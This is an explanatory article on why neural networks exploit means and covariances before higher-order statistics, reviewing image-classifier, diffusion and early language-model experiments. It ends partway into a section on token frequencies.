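# Why neural networks learn low-order statistics before higher-order ones

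## What low-order and higher-order statistics are

The distributional simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network to exploit simple statistics of its data earlier in training than complicated ones. The simple, or low-order, statistics are averages and pairwise correlations, such as the average brightness of each pixel in an image and how the brightness of one pixel varies with that of another. The complicated, or higher-order, statistics involve three or more quantities at once. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) proposed the bias under this name in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, a study of image classifiers, and other researchers have since found the same order in language models and image generators. *Position* (2026), which argues that a science of AI has to study training itself, calls this research "a promising foundation for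 scientific theory", though why networks learn in this order is less settled.

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns an output, such as a score for each possible label. A loss function turns the mismatch between the output and the right answer into a single number, the loss, and training consists of lowering the average loss. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The computer picks a small random batch of examples, works out how the loss on them would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

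new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss on the batch)

The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the move. Each update is called a training step. The rule has no explicit term for averages or correlations, so any order in which the network learns them must come from how the rule, the network and the data interact.

### Moments and cumulants

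An input is a list of d numbers, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and E[·] denotes an average over the data. A moment is the average of a product of coordinates, and its order is the number of factors, counted with repetition. So E[x₁] has order one, E[x₁x₂] and E[x₁²] have order two, and E[x₁²x₂] has order three.

Raw moments have a drawback: the high ones partly repeat the low ones. If two pixels are both bright on average, E[x₁x₂] is large even when the two vary independently. A cumulant is a moment with everything already implied by lower orders removed. At order one there is nothing to remove, and the cumulant is the mean. At order two it is the covariance:

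μᵢ = E[xᵢ]

Cᵢⱼ = E[xᵢxⱼ] − μᵢμⱼ

At order three it is enough to subtract the mean from each coordinate before averaging the product. From order four onward the pairwise part needs removing as well. For a single variable with mean zero, the fourth cumulant is

κ₄ = E[x⁴] − 3(E[x²])²

A fair coin that lands on +1 or −1 has mean 0, variance 1 and E[x⁴] = 1, which gives κ₄ = −2. A standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1) has E[x⁴] = 3, which gives κ₄ = 0. The two distributions agree at orders one and two but differ at order four. In general, the cumulants are the coefficients, up to factorials, of the expansion of log E[exp(t·x)] in powers of t.

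Low-order statistics are means and covariances. Higher-order statistics are everything from order three up. The line falls at two because of the Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ))

The mean μ and covariance matrix C completely determine a Gaussian distribution. The expansion of log E[exp(t·x)], whose coefficients give the cumulants, stops after the quadratic term, so every cumulant above order two is zero. A Gaussian's higher moments can be nonzero (E[x⁴] = 3 for a standard Gaussian), but they follow from the mean and covariance.

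The Gaussian is therefore the natural stand-in for data described only by its mean and covariance. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) justifies this choice by maximum entropy, because of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian adds the least further information. There is no equally clean stand-in once third cumulants are included. Refinetti and colleagues point out that, by a classical theorem, a cumulant expansion can have only one, two or infinitely many terms, so no distribution has nonzero third cumulants and exact zeros for all higher ones.

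The number of statistics also grows very fast with order. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers per image. The dataset therefore has 3,072 means, about 4.7 million distinct covariances and about 4.8 billion distinct third-order cumulants.

A statistic is useful to a classifier when it differs between the classes. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023) note in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* that two classes of photographs usually differ in their means, covariances and higher-order cumulants. To see what a higher order contributes on its own, one needs classes whose lower-order statistics match.

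### An example that needs the third moment

In this example, each input has three coordinates, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each either +1 or −1. Class A contains the four inputs for which x₁x₂x₃ = +1, and class B contains the four for which x₁x₂x₃ = −1. Within each class, all four inputs are equally likely.

| Class | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | x₁x₃ | x₂x₃ | x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
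| A | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| A | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| A | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Average, A** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **+1** |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average, B** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **−1** |

Every mean is zero in both classes. Every product of two different coordinates averages to zero, and every square equals 1, so both covariance matrices are the identity. A Gaussian fitted to class A is therefore the same Gaussian as one fitted to class B, and a classifier that knew only means and covariances could do no better than toss a coin. The classes first part at order three, where E[x₁x₂x₃] is +1 in one and −1 in the other. Since the means are zero, this third moment is also the third cumulant. (Some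 moments of higher odd order differ too, such as E[x₁³x₂x₃], but only because x₁³ equals x₁ here.)

The label in this example is the parity of the inputs, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. Parity has long been a standard hard case for gradient-based learning. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, attributes the difficulty to the lack of lower-order correlations to build on. The task gets harder when the relevant coordinates are mixed with irrelevant ones. With 100 coordinates there are 4,950 pairs but 161,700 triples, and a learner that has found two of the three relevant coordinates still does no better than chance.

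The order of a statistic depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. If we add u = x₁x₂ as a fourth coordinate, the classes differ in a covariance, because E[u·x₃] is +1 in class A and −1 in class B. *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) uses the same trick repeatedly, computing the parity of k inputs in a chain of k − 1 steps that each multiply two numbers. A claim about "low-order statistics" is therefore about a particular representation, which for images is normally raw pixels.

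In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) split an image into waves, each with an amplitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its crests fall). When the statistics of the images are the same at every position, the amplitudes determine all the pairwise correlations, and the phases affect only higher-order ones. An image that combines the phases of a bird picture with the amplitudes of a snake picture looks like a noisy bird. In this sense, edges and outlines, which are much of what a person would call the content of the picture, are higher-order statistics. Ricci and colleagues also constructed two classes of synthetic inputs by altering only phases. The classes have identical means and covariances and first differ in a fourth-order cumulant.

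### The conjecture

Refinetti and colleagues conjectured that a parametric model trained with SGD on a classification task "discriminates its inputs using increasingly higher-order input statistics as training progresses".

The wording is narrower in some ways than later usage. It covers only classification, whereas *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the bias in SGD-trained networks generally and extends it to language models, where token frequencies take the place of moments. The wording also concerns only what the model uses to tell its inputs apart. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has learned every cumulant of a given order, which would be hard to believe because a CIFAR-10 image has 4.8 billion third-order cumulants. Nor does the wording specify when learning happens. On the three-coordinate data, it predicts no early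 success, since there is no low-order difference to use.

The conjecture also doesn't explain why networks learn statistics in this order. *Position* raises the possibility that networks may favour patterns that occur unusually often, and that nature, or the way people collect data, happens to make those patterns easy to describe with low-order statistics. In that case, a statistic's low order would only be correlated with whatever makes it easy to learn. Classes with matching low-order statistics help test this, because experimenters can choose the order of the statistic that distinguishes them.

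### Three meanings of "first"

"Networks learn low-order statistics first" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

The conjecture is about order in training time. When one network trains on one source of data, its behaviour early in the run depends only on the data's means and covariances. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from CIFAR-10 images. For roughly the first thousand steps, it did equally well on real images and on Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance, and after that it did better on the real images.

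To find the **order in number of examples**, one trains many networks, each on a dataset of a different size, and compares their best results. Refinetti and colleagues did this with a perceptron, a network of a single neuron. When the dataset was small, training on the real data gave the same test error as training on a Gaussian approximation of it. The errors differed only when the dataset was larger. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) predicts a similar progression from simple shortcuts to complex features, with each change occurring when there is enough data to justify the more complex description.

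The number of examples needed to learn a statistic, its sample complexity, depends on the learner as well as the statistic. Székely and colleagues found that distinguishing two classes with the same mean and covariance requires about d examples with unlimited computing power, but about d² for a wide class of efficient algorithms. With the simple denoiser that Bardone and colleagues analysed, SGD needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d to learn the covariance and at least d³ to learn the fourth cumulant. At d = 100, ignoring constants, that is 100 examples for the covariance and at least a million for the fourth cumulant.

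In that analysis every step uses a fresh example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples and the two kinds of order coincide. Ordinary training reuses its data, so the two can differ, even running in opposite directions. Paren trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, on parity tasks for a fixed 10,000 steps and found that more distinct examples could lower the final accuracy. Accuracy on the training data was also low, so the cause was slow optimisation rather than poor generalisation. In one comparison, a wider transformer with 240,000 examples and 20,000 steps did worse than a narrower one with 8,000 examples and 10,000 steps. The distinction matters for explaining the bias because an explanation based on the size of gradients is primarily about training time, while one based on a tradeoff between loss and complexity is primarily about the amount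 of data.

A trained network can rely little on the statistics it learned first. Székely and colleagues report that when Refinetti and colleagues removed the higher-order cumulants of each class from the CIFAR-10 training images, the test accuracy of deep networks fell by up to 65 percentage points. Good final performance evidently needs the higher orders. Belrose and colleagues found that early in training, their networks could classify synthetic images that had the right means and covariances and little else. The networks largely lost this ability later, and their accuracy on these images often fell below chance.

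That seems to clash with an older result, but the two groups tested different things. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) found that networks retain what they learn early, up to the point where they fit every training example. Nakkiran and colleagues used real data, and their networks continued to classify correctly the examples that a simple classifier gets right. Belrose and colleagues used images that have the low-order statistics without the higher-order structure that normally accompanies them. A network could easily pass the first test and fail the second if, by the end of training, it recognises the same photographs by other means.

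### Simple functions and simple statistics

The older result also concerns a different kind of simplicity. Nakkiran and colleagues asked whether a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the inputs and compares it with a threshold, could explain a network's early performance. They measured how much information the network's predictions carry about the true label, then how much of that information disappears once one knows the linear classifier's answer. On one CIFAR-10 task, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the information at the end of the first phase of training, while a random classifier that was equally informative about the label accounted for 31%. This is evidence about the function the network computes. Only the network's predictions need to be nearly linear, so the boundary it draws between classes may still be complicated.

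Other researchers call a function simple if it has low frequencies, if its boundary has few straight pieces or if it has a short description. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats several of these definitions as not equivalent. Paren expects them to agree fairly well in practice, except in carefully constructed cases. Unlike all of these definitions, the distributional simplicity bias is about the data, specifically which properties of the training distribution affect the network at a given time.

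The perceptron shows how far the two can separate. It has one weight per coordinate, and its output is

ŷ = σ(w·x / √d)

where σ is a fixed S-shaped curve. Its boundary in a two-dimensional plot is a straight line at the start of training and a straight line at the end. Refinetti and colleagues trained one to separate points drawn from two rectangles. The direction of the line at first reflected only the difference between the class means, then the means together with the covariances, and finally higher-order cumulants too, which brought it close to the best possible line. Batterman and Woodward (2025), two philosophers of science who discuss the experiment in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, draw the same lesson: this model never learns an increasingly complex function.

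The three-coordinate example is a simpler case in which a very simple function, a linear rule with a threshold, can exploit a higher-order statistic. The rule answers A when x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is negative and B when it is positive, which is right for six of the eight inputs. In class A the sum equals +3 once and −1 three times; in class B it equals −3 once and +1 three times. The mean and variance of the sum are the same in both classes, but its skew, a third-order statistic, is opposite. A linear model that outputs a plain weighted sum and is fitted by squared error learns nothing from this example, because the label is uncorrelated with every coordinate and the best weights are therefore all zero. Székely and colleagues have models of this sort in mind when they write that linear networks cannot detect a difference between classes with equal means and covariances.

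Conversely, a difference in low-order statistics can require a curved boundary. Suppose two classes are Gaussian clouds centred on the same point, one tight and one wide. They differ only in their covariances, but the best boundary between them is a circle.

Neither kind of simplicity implies the other, but Refinetti and colleagues see a link. Almost any model behaves as if it were linear in its weights while they are close to their starting values, then as if it were quadratic, and so on. In the perceptron, raising the degree brings in the class means first, then the covariances and later the higher-order cumulants, though some added degrees contribute nothing new. But in networks that learn their own features, this approximation fails early in training, while the ordering by data statistics continues much longer. The shape of a network's boundary is therefore a poor guide to the statistics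 that produced it, and an experimenter who wants to know which statistics a network is using has to change the data.

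## How experiments on images show which statistics a network uses

Experimenters can find out which statistics a network uses by changing the images it trains on, as Refinetti and colleagues did, or by changing only the test images, as Belrose and colleagues did. Most later experiments are variants of one of these designs.

Belrose and colleagues also proposed a definition of "using" a statistic, which has two conditions. A network uses statistics up to order k if

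- images of one class that receive the statistics of another class, up to order k, lead the network to answer with the other class, and
- deleting whatever information the orders above k add does not hurt the network's performance.

Neither condition is enough alone. A network that labels every image "cat" keeps the same accuracy when the higher-order statistics are removed, and one that uses statistics of every order may still change its answer when only the covariances change. Real networks meet both conditions to some degree, so the results are curves of accuracy over training.

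### Training on clones

A clone dataset is a synthetic dataset that reproduces chosen statistics of a real one. Refinetti and colleagues made clones of CIFAR-10, trained a separate network on each, and measured how accurately these networks classified real CIFAR-10 photographs during training. As long as a network trained on a clone is as accurate as one trained on real photographs, the statistics missing from the clone have made no difference to accuracy.

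The simplest useful clone replaces the images in each class with samples from a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, so the ten classes together form a Gaussian mixture. The next clone would also match the third cumulants and have all higher cumulants equal to zero, but no such distribution exists, so the researchers used image generators instead.

The images in the next clone come from ten generative adversarial networks, one per class, each trained to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The standard training method gave attractive images with the wrong covariance and sometimes even the wrong mean. The clone therefore uses a variant called the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), which fixed this. The most realistic clone, cifar5m, was already available from other researchers. Its images come from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise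 step by step, and a separate classifier labelled them.

The main experiment used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. Every copy started from the same initial weights.

| Clone | What it reproduces for each class | Steps for which ResNet18 keeps pace with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | Mean and covariance | About 50 |
| WGAN | Mean, covariance and some higher-order structure | About 1,000 |
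| cifar5m | The same, more realistically | About 2,000 |

At 128 images per step, 50 steps cover 6,400 images, about an eighth of the training set. Two thousand steps cover about five of the run's 200 passes through the training set.

The clones rank as the conjecture predicts, but only the figure of 50 corresponds to a definite order, because the Gaussian mixture has no structure above order two within a class. The WGAN and cifar5m images contain statistics of every order, some accurate and some not. The experiment therefore shows that means and covariances are enough only at first and that the network then needs increasingly realistic data, but it doesn't show a network moving from third-order to fourth-order statistics.

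Some evidence suggests that a network doesn't learn all the statistics of one order at once. The WGAN and cifar5m images presumably differ from each other and from CIFAR-10 in their third and fourth cumulants. If accuracy depended on the full third cumulant, the WGAN and cifar5m curves should have split soon after they left the Gaussian one, but they stayed together for much longer. Refinetti and colleagues suggest that only part of the cumulant matters at that stage, perhaps a few dominant directions.

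Some of the 50-step match would occur with almost any clone. *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans* (2024) reports that networks begin by learning how common each label is, regardless of the input. CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so a network at this point gets about 10% right whatever images it was trained on. The match is therefore evidence about means and covariances only after accuracy rises above 10%.

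It is also a little unclear why the match ends. Refinetti and colleagues describe sampling each colour channel from its own set of Gaussians, which would leave out the covariances between channels, such as those between the red and blue values of a pixel. The network trained on real photographs may therefore have pulled ahead partly because of pairwise correlations that the clone lacked. Those correlations can't fully explain the result, because a two-layer network trained on greyscale images, where the problem doesn't arise, showed the same progression.

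A deeper limitation is that equal accuracy does not prove that two networks compute the same thing. If each classifies 5,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, they could be right about the same 5,000 images or have none in common. If their successes were independent, they would share about 2,500. The shared starting weights make similar computation more likely, but checking this would require comparing the networks image by image or layer by layer. Refinetti and colleagues call for finer measures of this kind.

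### Other networks and other starting points

The progression also appeared in LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, and in DenseNet121, a much deeper one. It does not depend on convolutional filters, because it also appeared in a vision transformer, which has no convolutions and treats the image as a sequence of patches.

Later in training, the results depended on the architecture. The two-layer network classified real photographs better after training on the Gaussian mixture than after training on the WGAN images, whereas LeNet did better after training on the WGAN images. A simple network apparently gains more from exact means and covariances than from approximate higher-order structure that it can hardly use.

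Refinetti and colleagues also tested whether the Gaussian clone failed after a while only because one Gaussian per class is a crude description. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five, one of animals and the other of vehicles plus birds. Birds went with the vehicles because photographs of birds and ships both tend to have blue backgrounds. One clone had a single Gaussian for each group, and another had five for each group, or ten in total. A mixture of five Gaussians with different centres is not Gaussian, so the second clone contained some higher-order statistics. Yet LeNet kept pace with normal training for the same number of steps on both clones. The division of each group into five classes was therefore not the next thing the network learned from the real images. That division did help eventually, and the clone with ten Gaussians gave better final results.

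A more serious worry is that the bias could be an artefact of how people initialise networks. Networks normally start with small, independent random weights. A neuron in a fully connected first layer adds up thousands of pixel values, each multiplied by its own random weight. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is close to Gaussian, so the total may carry almost no trace of the higher-order statistics.

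To test this, Refinetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a ResNet18 that had already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Its weights were large and strongly correlated, so the argument from the central limit theorem no longer applied. The network learned faster and reached a higher final accuracy, but the clones fell behind in the same order. The bias therefore doesn't require random initial weights. This is surprising because a network trained on ImageNet must already have features sensitive to edges and shapes, but it evidently need not use them first on a new task.

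### Testing on synthetic images

A clone experiment compares networks with different training histories. Belrose and colleagues wanted to examine normally trained networks, so they trained only on real images and paused at intervals to test on synthetic ones. To make the synthetic images, they needed one method for deleting higher-order information and another for transferring low-order statistics between classes.

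For deletion they used maximum entropy, which for a given mean and covariance means a Gaussian. The procedure for second-order images is short:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the real images in a class.
2. Draw new images from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance.
3. Give them the label of the class and measure the network's accuracy.

CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class from which to estimate 4.7 million covariances, so Belrose and colleagues applied a standard correction in step 1. The Gaussian in step 2 is unbounded, so it can produce values outside the pixel range of 0 to 255, which a network might detect. They therefore made another set of images by using gradient descent to adjust the pixels of a synthetic batch. The adjustment moved the batch's means and covariances towards the target values, kept every pixel within range and maximized an estimate of the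 entropy.

For the first-order images, each pixel was drawn independently from the values it takes in the class. This preserves each pixel's spread and skew as well as its mean, but it removes the statistics that involve several pixels, which are nearly all of those above first order.

The synthetic images resemble the real ones more closely for some datasets than for others. When they match only the means, covariances and limits on pixel values, synthetic versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, are easy to read, but synthetic CIFAR-10 images look nothing like their classes.

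To transfer statistics, Belrose and colleagues used optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while moving the points as little as possible. For a single pixel whose values are Gaussian in both distributions, each value stays the same number of standard deviations above or below the mean. Suppose a pixel has mean 100 and standard deviation 20 in aeroplane photographs, and mean 160 and standard deviation 40 in bird photographs. A value of 110 is half a standard deviation above the aeroplane mean, so it moves to 180.

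For a whole image x from a source class with mean μₛ and covariance Cₛ, and a target class with mean μₜ and covariance Cₜ, the rule becomes

T(x) = M(x − μₛ) + μₜ

M = Cₛ^(−½) (Cₛ^(½) Cₜ Cₛ^(½))^(½) Cₛ^(−½)

Subtracting μₛ and adding μₜ replaces the mean. Multiplying by the matrix M changes the covariance from Cₛ to M Cₛ M, and substituting the formula for M gives

M Cₛ M = Cₛ^(−½) (Cₛ^(½) Cₜ Cₛ^(½)) Cₛ^(−½) = Cₜ

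The edited aeroplane images have exactly the same mean and covariance as the bird images. The calculation does not require the images to be Gaussian, and the edited images keep their original non-Gaussian structure, but stretched and rotated. Ten classes give 90 such maps, one for each ordered pair of classes.

Belrose and colleagues also made gentler edits that leave the correlations between pixels mostly intact. One of these, quantile normalisation, changes each pixel separately but keeps its percentile, so a value at the 30th percentile among dog photographs becomes the value at the 30th percentile among goldfish photographs. In their example, a Pekinese edited to match the goldfish class still plainly looks like a dog, though its fur is slightly reddish and the grass is darker.

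### What the synthetic images revealed

Belrose and colleagues counted an answer on an edited image as correct if the network named the target class. A network unaffected by the edit would keep naming the source class and score well below 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, all the networks scored well above 10% at some point during training. On images given another class's mean and covariance, ConvNeXt V2, a modern convolutional network, peaked at over 40% after 1,024 training steps. Accuracy on images edited by quantile normalisation peaked earlier, at about 512 steps, which fits the idea that networks learn means before covariances.

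A score of 40% also means the network did not classify most of the edited images as the target class. Some of these failures must be ordinary error, since a network at this stage misclassifies many unedited photographs too. The rest suggest that even at the peak the network did not rely only on means and covariances.

Maximum-entropy images gave similar results. Accuracy on first-order images peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on second-order images. On some datasets, certain networks briefly did better on images with independent pixels than on real photographs. If a network compares an image with class averages, images with independent pixels are easier to classify because their random deviations largely cancel over thousands of values. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels deviate together, so the errors add up.

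Accuracy on synthetic images declined after peaking, but only slightly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. For these two datasets, means and covariances are enough to produce realistic images, so a fully trained network can still recognise them. The steep decline on other datasets therefore probably occurs because their synthetic images are so unlike real ones. It isn't good evidence that the network has stopped using means and covariances on real photographs.

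SVHN, a dataset of photographs of house numbers, partly broke the pattern. No network ever beat random guessing on its first-order images. Belrose and colleagues attribute this to the great variety of colours, fonts and backgrounds. If some digits are light on dark and others dark on light, they roughly cancel in the average, so the class means differ little. A network can't use a low-order difference that barely exists, so this exception doesn't count against the conjecture.

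Network size had little effect. Belrose and colleagues trained five sizes of ConvNeXt V2 and five roughly matching sizes of Swin Transformer V2, and the curves within each family nearly coincided. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why networks learn higher-order statistics later. They also trained RegNet-Y, another convolutional network, with SGD instead of the adaptive optimiser they used elsewhere, and without gradually increasing the learning rate at the start. It showed the same pattern. Such training settings do affect the step counts, however, so the 1,024 steps for ConvNeXt and the 50 steps for ResNet18 are not directly comparable.

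The method is weakest above order two. If pixel values were unbounded, there would generally be no maximum-entropy distribution once the third moments were also fixed. Bounding the pixel values solves that problem, but the resulting images still have nonzero cumulants above order three. They also take much longer to generate. Belrose and colleagues built a dataset called CIFARNet, with 200,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in ten classes much like those of CIFAR-10. Second-order synthetic versions took about 65 seconds on one graphics processor, while third-order versions took 36 hours. The full table of third-order statistics for a class would have filled nearly eight terabytes, so the program worked on slices of it.

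Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies the memory needed for optimal transport by 16 and the computation by 64, and Belrose and colleagues stopped at 64 × 64 pixels. Refinetti and colleagues did not test ImageNet because it would have required a generator for each of its 1,000 classes. Both main experiments therefore use small images in about ten classes. The CIFARNet results resembled those for CIFAR-10, but peak accuracy on second-order images was somewhat lower, which may mean that networks start using higher-order statistics sooner when images are larger.

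### Removing low-order differences from the training data

If networks learn low-order statistics first, erasing the low-order differences between classes should slow their learning. Quirke and Belrose (2025) tested this on CIFAR-10, CIFARNet and SVHN in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*. One edit gave all classes the same mean while changing the images as little as possible. Another, which they call QLEACE, gave all classes the same mean and covariance.

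They trained networks on larger and larger portions of each dataset and measured the area under the curve of validation loss against dataset size. A larger area means the data are harder to learn. This is evidence about which statistics networks can learn from fewer examples, whereas the experiments above concern which statistics they learn earlier in training. The gradient-based edit, explained below, is another way of removing differences in means and covariances. For CIFAR-10 with normalised pixel values, the areas were as follows:

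| Network | Unedited | Same means | Same means and covariances (QLEACE) | Gradient-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 | 10.02 |
| LeNet | 5.62 | 6.59 | 8.68 | 8.71 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 | 5.37 |
| Swin Transformer V2 | 8.18 | 9.00 | 9.08 | 9.29 |

Equalising the means made learning harder for every network, although for ConvNeXt in this table the difference is within the margin of error. For the feedforward network and LeNet, equalising the covariances as well made it harder still. But ConvNeXt learned the QLEACE images far more easily than the originals.

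Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring and trace it to how QLEACE equalises the covariances, which is by applying a different transformation to each class. The original pixel values all lie in the same box, from 0 to 255 in every coordinate, and each class's transformation squashes and tilts that box differently. A powerful network can learn to recognise the resulting shapes, so the edit removes one kind of information about the label but adds another. The result for ConvNeXt therefore isn't a clean counterexample to the bias.

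The timing of the backfiring even supports it. Since the classes had equal means and covariances, the added information was entirely higher-order. In the early epochs (passes through the training data), ConvNeXt and Swin learned more slowly from QLEACE images than from any others. After about 16 epochs the loss dropped abruptly, and it ended lower than on unedited data. So the networks were late to learn the most useful information in the dataset. A preference for frequent patterns, the alternative that *Position* suggests, does not obviously explain this delay, because the same transformation acts on every image in a class.

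Quirke and Belrose also tried edits that avoid adding information. One adjusted the pixels of the training images by gradient descent until the classes had almost the same means and covariances, while keeping each image close enough to the original that people can still identify it easily. This made learning harder for all four networks, though only slightly for ConvNeXt, as the table shows. Another edit applied a single transformation to all classes, removing the directions in which their variances differed most. In most cases this made the data easier to learn than equalising the means alone did, possibly because it evened out the variances in a way that helps training. They advise treating the erasure of covariance differences with caution. The evidence for the bias is fairly consistent for means, but for covariances it depends on the network and the method.

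### Swapping phases between textures

Ricci and colleagues swapped the phases between two classes of images, an edit that leaves the images looking more natural. They trained a two-layer network to distinguish small patches of cotton from patches of lace, then tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with the amplitudes of their own class but the phases of the other. The swap leaves the pairwise correlations intact because a texture has nearly the same statistics at every position.

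Once the network began to improve, it did about equally well on both sets, so it was using amplitudes alone. Later its performance on the swapped patches fell behind, which means the phases had begun to influence its answers. This agrees with the results from Gaussian images, which look like noise, unlike the test images here.

Ricci and colleagues also trained networks on altered textures. When they set every amplitude to one, so that cotton and lace differed only in their phases, learning started much later. When they instead gave both classes the amplitudes of one class, the phases were still the only difference, but learning started considerably sooner than with flat amplitudes. A ResNet18 behaved similarly on ten broad classes from ImageNet and on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. Low-order statistics can therefore speed up the learning of higher-order ones even when they contain no information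 about the label. This makes experiments that erase low-order differences harder to interpret, because the edit may affect the speed of learning by changing the shape of the covariance as well as by removing information.

### Networks that generate images

These experiments all involve classification. Bardone and colleagues extended the finding to diffusion models, which learn from images without labels. They trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, to predict the noise added to greyscale CIFAR-10 images. They tested it on two Gaussian clones, one with the real mean and covariance and one with the real mean but no correlations between pixels.

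At first the loss was the same on the real images and both clones. Performance stopped improving first on the clone without correlations, and it became better on the real images than on the other clone only after about 1,000 steps of 100 images each. The same sequence appeared on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, at 80 × 80 pixels, though the curves were noisier.

Equal performance is easier to interpret here than in classification. Let y be a noisy image, a weighted sum of a clean image x and noise z. Suppose the network's prediction of the noise is a linear function of y plus a constant, Ay + b. Its average squared error is

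E‖Ay + b − z‖²

Multiplying this out gives only products of at most two coordinates of x and z. The average therefore depends only on the mean and covariance of the images, so it must be the same for real images and the matching Gaussian clone. Once the losses differ, the network can no longer be computing a function of this kind. A more complicated function could also happen to give equal losses, but equal losses over a long stretch, on two datasets, are what one would expect from a denoiser that is still nearly linear.

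Bardone and colleagues also present a theory of a much simpler denoiser, but they do not expect its timescales to match those of the U-Net.

### How distinct the stages are

In a small replication, *Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data*, Üre, Demir and Doğan (2026) trained a two-layer network to distinguish standard Gaussian inputs from non-Gaussian ones with adjustable skew and other higher-order statistics. They tested it on the same task and on a version that replaced the non-Gaussian class with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. The network learned to use the low-order differences first and the higher-order ones later. The coordinates in this task were independent, so its higher-order statistics were only properties of single coordinates, such as skew. The result was the same on artificial T-shirt images from a generator trained on Fashion-MNIST. This is useful confirmation from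 a separate group, but on a narrow range of data.

Synthetic tasks can make the stages look more distinct than they are in photographs. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, trained a two-layer network to tell apart two classes that differed in their mean along one direction, in their covariance along another and in higher-order cumulants along a third. The error fell in stages separated by long plateaus, and the network began using the higher-order cumulants only after more than a million training steps.

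On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the same network's loss fell smoothly. Tests on Gaussian clones showed that it moved quickly from using low-order structure to using higher-order structure, with no plateau in between. Ricci and colleagues likewise saw no large gap on their textures between when the network began to improve and when it began to use phases. In photographs, a network is still improving its use of means and covariances when it begins to use higher-order statistics.

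## Token frequencies and the order in which language models learn them

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In the usual training task, it is given the beginning of a passage and assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that comes next. Tokens are labels rather than quantities, so text has no obvious mean or covariance. Researchers needed an equivalent of these statistics before they could test the distributional simplicity bias on text.

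### Why token frequencies are moments

The equivalent is how often tokens occur, alone or together. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, "hot" and "tea", and every text is two words long. We can write "hot" as (1, 0) and "tea" as (0, 1), which is called one-hot encoding because each word gets a single 1. A text then becomes four numbers. The first two, x₁ and x₂, record whether the first word is "hot" or "tea", and x₃ and x₄ do the same for the second word. Here is a collection of ten texts:

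| Text | Copies | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₁x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot tea | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| tea hot | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| hot hot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tea tea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average over the ten texts** | | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | **0.6** |

The average of x₁ is the share of texts that begin with "hot", which is a unigram frequency. The product x₁x₄ equals 1 only for "hot tea", so its average is the frequency of that bigram, 0.6. If the two words were independent, this frequency would be 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The covariance of x₁ and x₄ is the difference, 0.6 − 0.49 = 0.11. Squaring a coordinate doesn't change it, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so the squares add no new information.

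Belrose and colleagues proved that this works for any finite vocabulary and any fixed text length. In their first theorem, they show that every moment of the one-hot encoding equals an n-gram statistic, and vice versa. They define an n-gram statistic as the probability that n particular tokens appear at n particular positions.

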